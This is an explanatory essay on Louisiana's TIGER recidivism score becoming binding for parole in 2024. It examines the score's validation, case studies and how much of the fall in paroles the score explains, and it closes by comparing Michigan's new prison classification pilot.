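The rating comes from TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), which the state corrections department developed with researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) about a decade ago. They designed it to identify the people most likely to return to prison so that those people could get more addiction counselling, therapy and job training. In 2017 the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a US federal agency, awarded almost $1 million to test and expand TIGER, with services for up to 1,000 people at moderate to high risk.

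The parole board began using the scores in 2018, and low ones helped some people get out. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) describes Theortric Givens, who left prison after 44 years partly because TIGER rated him low risk. The rating also affected how many votes a prisoner needed. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) changed the rules like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
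| Votes needed on a three-member panel | Two if the prisoner met a list of conditions, otherwise three | Three |
| Low-risk rating | Needed for release on two votes | Needed for any release |
| Time without a major disciplinary offence | 12 months, for release on two votes | 36 months, for any release |

A moderate rating used to create a presumption against parole that a panel could override if all three members agreed, but panels can no longer override the rating.

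The Legislature did not choose a new cut-off for parole eligibility, although a mistake about parole does very different harm from a mistake about a training course. If a needless course does 1 unit of harm and failing to help someone who then reoffends does 9, the threshold for offering the course is a 10% risk. If needlessly refusing parole does as much harm as paroling someone who reoffends, the threshold for refusing it is 50%. A person with a 30% risk should therefore get both the course and parole. A label designed for assigning courses could be wrong for parole decisions even if it is well calibrated.

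The law requires only that the tool be "validated" and approved by the head of the corrections department. That official could change the eligibility of thousands of people by approving a tool with a different cut-off. Parole board members can't make an exception, even for someone they have just interviewed.

### What goes into the score

According to ProPublica, TIGER's factors include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and past parole revocations. Most are fixed before the prison sentence begins, and none reflects what the person has done in prison to change. PATTERN, by contrast, counts both completed courses and misconduct in prison. Leaving out conduct in prison makes a TIGER score harder for the person to improve. It also makes the score less accurate if such conduct helps to predict reoffending in Louisiana too.

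The evidence on TIGER's accuracy comes mainly from its developers. LSU reports that TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced, and that it draws on 15 years of records covering more than 100,000 releases. LSU doesn't define "accurate". If the 80% is the share of correct predictions, TIGER does far better than COMPAS did in Broward County. If it is an AUC of 0.80, TIGER does better than any of the sentencing tools in the larger independent studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed. Either result would be impressive enough to need outside confirmation. The 2017 grant was meant to pay for an independent evaluation, but the award record includes no results.

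LSU describes ten-fold cross-validation for newer versions of the tool. The researchers divide their data into ten parts, fit the model to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. This shows whether a model has merely memorised its data, but not whether it still works for people released ten years later or in a different system.

LSU also does not give the chance of return at each risk level, the figure that matters most when deciding whether to refuse parole. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections reports that overall, nearly 43% of people return within five years of release, whether for breaking the conditions of their supervision or for committing new crimes. A tool built to predict this outcome could give the same rating to someone likely to miss a curfew and someone likely to commit a robbery.

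### Two men with the same rating

Calvin Alexander, whom ProPublica interviewed by letter, is 70 and nearly blind, and uses a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences and had a parole hearing scheduled for September 2024. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to him that his moderate rating made him ineligible. Parole violations count heavily in TIGER, and decades earlier he had violated his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew.

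Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, including two parole revocations, when he went before the board in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun. His warden praised his work on his addictions. A board member asked Allen whether he thought he could prove the assessment wrong, and the panel voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, was driving a truck full time and had not violated his parole.

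Allen's success doesn't show that TIGER was wrong about him. If 40 of every 100 people with a moderate rating returned to prison, 60 would not, so reporters could find many men like Allen even if the score were perfectly calibrated. The board had also picked him out as a good prospect, so his success is weak evidence about moderate-risk prisoners in general. Alexander is still in prison, so his case can't test the prediction.

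His case is better evidence against making the score binding. A tool based on criminal history is likely to miss that he is blind and uses a wheelchair. These facts aren't decisive, since a man in a wheelchair can still sell drugs or break a curfew, but they justify a hearing.

Louisiana could test the score properly by counting how many people at each risk level return to prison, because many of the people the score excludes from parole still leave early on "good time", a sentence reduction the law grants for good behaviour. However, the state would no longer learn how moderate-risk people chosen by the parole board would have done.

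### How much of the fall in parole is due to the score

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, though some of them would be ineligible for parole anyway. ProPublica reported that paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect in August 2024. Its January 2026 analysis compared the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 with the two years after:

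| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Paroles | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings ending in parole | 48% | 26% |

The score can explain only part of the drop in paroles. It affects who gets a hearing, but the board also became much less likely to release the people it heard. At the old rate of 48%, the 714 hearings would have led to about 343 paroles rather than 185.

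The timing is an even stronger reason to doubt that the score caused the fall in paroles. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 71 paroles in 2024. If the board granted six a month from August, it granted about 41 in the previous seven months, also about six a month, so most of the fall happened before the score rule began. The Legislature's record of the bill gives an earlier effective date, 29 April, but even if all 41 paroles came before then, that would be about ten a month. In 2025, the first full year under the rule, paroles rose to 114.

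The change of governor is a more likely cause of the early decline. Landry campaigned against early release and has appointed five of the board's seven members. ProPublica found that two of his appointees voted for parole in about 21% of cases, roughly half the rate of the chair, whom his predecessor appointed.

The cancelled hearings give a rough idea of how many paroles the score prevented. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings between August and mid-December 2024 because of prisoners' ratings, or about 16 a month. If 48% of those prisoners would otherwise have won parole, the rule prevented about eight paroles a month. At the newer rate of 26%, it prevented about four. Both estimates leave out people who never got a hearing date because of their rating, so the full effect is probably larger, but it would have to be several times larger to account for a fall of 26 paroles a month.

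The law's other changes also limit parole. Tyrone Charles was 20 when police arrested him for armed robbery, and he had served three decades when he asked for parole in July 2025. One member of a three-person panel voted no, which was enough to keep him in prison. Under the old law, two votes in favor would have been enough to release him if he met the conditions. The three-year disciplinary rule also excludes people, but there is no separate count of them.

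The board says another reason is that its cases have become harder. The share of prisoners convicted of violent offences rose from about 43% in 2012 to more than 55% in 2025. A 2017 law had also made more nonviolent prisoners eligible for parole, and most of them had left prison. These trends probably contributed to a gradual decline, but they can't explain a sudden drop at the start of 2024.

### The case for the rule

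Senator Patrick McMath, the bill's author, said that unrealistic applications were delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica replied that the number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. This fall doesn't quite refute him, because it doesn't show how many people were waiting. A cut-off saves the board time, particularly if it would have refused nearly everyone above the cut-off.

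But if the purpose was to help deserving prisoners, it doesn't seem to have worked. The people the board heard in 2025 should all have had low ratings and three years without a major disciplinary offence, yet it paroled only 29% of them. Before 2024, it paroled about half of a less carefully screened group. A moderate score now makes a prisoner ineligible for parole, while a prisoner with a low score gets only a hearing that will probably end in refusal. This is close to the opposite of the Wisconsin court's approach, which gives courts more freedom to use low scores than high ones.

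The argument from consistency is better. Before the law took effect, some board members refused everyone with a moderate or high score, while others gave more weight to what a prisoner had achieved, so the outcome depended partly on who was on the panel. The rule treats everyone with a moderate rating alike. Members still disagree widely about low-risk prisoners, though, and because the vote must be unanimous, the strictest member of each panel decides.

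Supporters also say the reforms protect the public. Keeping people in prison longer does prevent crimes they would have committed if released earlier. But about 23% of the people the board paroled returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of everyone released. This suggests that the board chose fairly well while it was still free to release people like Allen, though it doesn't prove that parole reduces reoffending, because the board picked people it thought were good risks.

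### Objections and remedies

Alexander told ProPublica that officials said he could do nothing to change his score. The law takes account of rehabilitation by requiring 100 hours of pre-release classes where available, any necessary drug treatment and at least one educational or job course. But completing these can't make up for a moderate rating. A prisoner whose score depends on an arrest at 15 and a revocation at 40 therefore has less reason to take the courses, other than to earn good time.

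Several former board members accepted TIGER as one factor among many and objected only to making it decisive. One reason not to make it decisive is that risk tools contain errors. When coding mistakes in PATTERN put federal prisoners in too high a risk category, the prisoners could at least petition a warden. In Louisiana, a similar mistake would cancel the hearing at which someone might have pointed it out. A biased factor would have the same effect. The economist Megan Stevenson argues that TIGER's use of drug convictions disadvantages Black prisoners because police watch their neighbourhoods more closely.

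The remaining way around the score is commutation, a reduction of the sentence. It requires four votes from the Board of Pardons and then the governor's approval, which makes it a slow and political remedy for a score based on wrong data. The board expects more applications as people lose access to parole.

The legal scholar Sonja Starr argues that the rule may violate the US Constitution's ban on increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Louisiana has abolished parole for nearly all offences committed from August 2024, so almost everyone the score rule affects committed their crime before the rule existed. Yet Parole Project's *Our Perspective on Louisiana's 2024 Crime Special Session* (2024), from a group that helps people leaving prison, assured readers that anyone already eligible for parole would remain so.

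Alexander has lost a real chance of release, probably for good, because he can't improve his score. The state could correctly reply that parole was always discretionary, so nobody has lost a release they were entitled to. As of late 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the argument.

The Louisiana Legislature's 2025 amendments left the low-risk condition in *RS 15:574.2*, the main parole statute, and a 2026 act kept the same requirement for people who committed their crimes as juveniles. The board now reviews the risks and needs of people whose scores bar them from parole but who are about to leave on good time, and decides whether particular conditions of supervision would help them. This change is useful and much closer to what TIGER's developers intended.

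### Michigan's prison classification pilot

Michigan plans to use a new score for decisions inside prison. *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026) reports that the state corrections department was due to start a pilot in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The department developed the system with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states.

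The score predicts violence in prison and helps determine which of four security levels a person is held at. The level affects how freely people can move, how closely staff watch them and which activities they can join. People at lower levels may have more access to job training and higher education. A wrong rating can therefore do real harm, but it doesn't directly determine when someone leaves prison. The system will also update as new information arrives, so a prisoner's behaviour should be able to change the result, unlike with TIGER.

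It is less clear what staff will be able to change, and the department's announcement doesn't mention overrides. A Russian-language article, *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности*, reports that committees of staff appointed by the warden have made these decisions until now and that the algorithm will become a key factor. If staff need a supervisor's approval to depart from the score, for example, the score will work as a presumption rather than as advice.

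The department expects the system to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but has not published its calculation or any independent validation. If the old system had an AUC of 0.60, a 30% increase would bring it to 0.78, which would be a large improvement. But if the 30% applies only to the old system's advantage over chance, which has an AUC of 0.50, the new AUC would be 0.63.

Even an accurate rating may not determine where a prisoner is held. The officers' union told the Associated Press that a shortage of high-security beds leaves many of the most dangerous prisoners in lower-security units (*Assaults on Prison Staff Have Increased in Michigan*, 2026). A better score can't fix that shortage, though the department has announced 870 more high-security beds since January.
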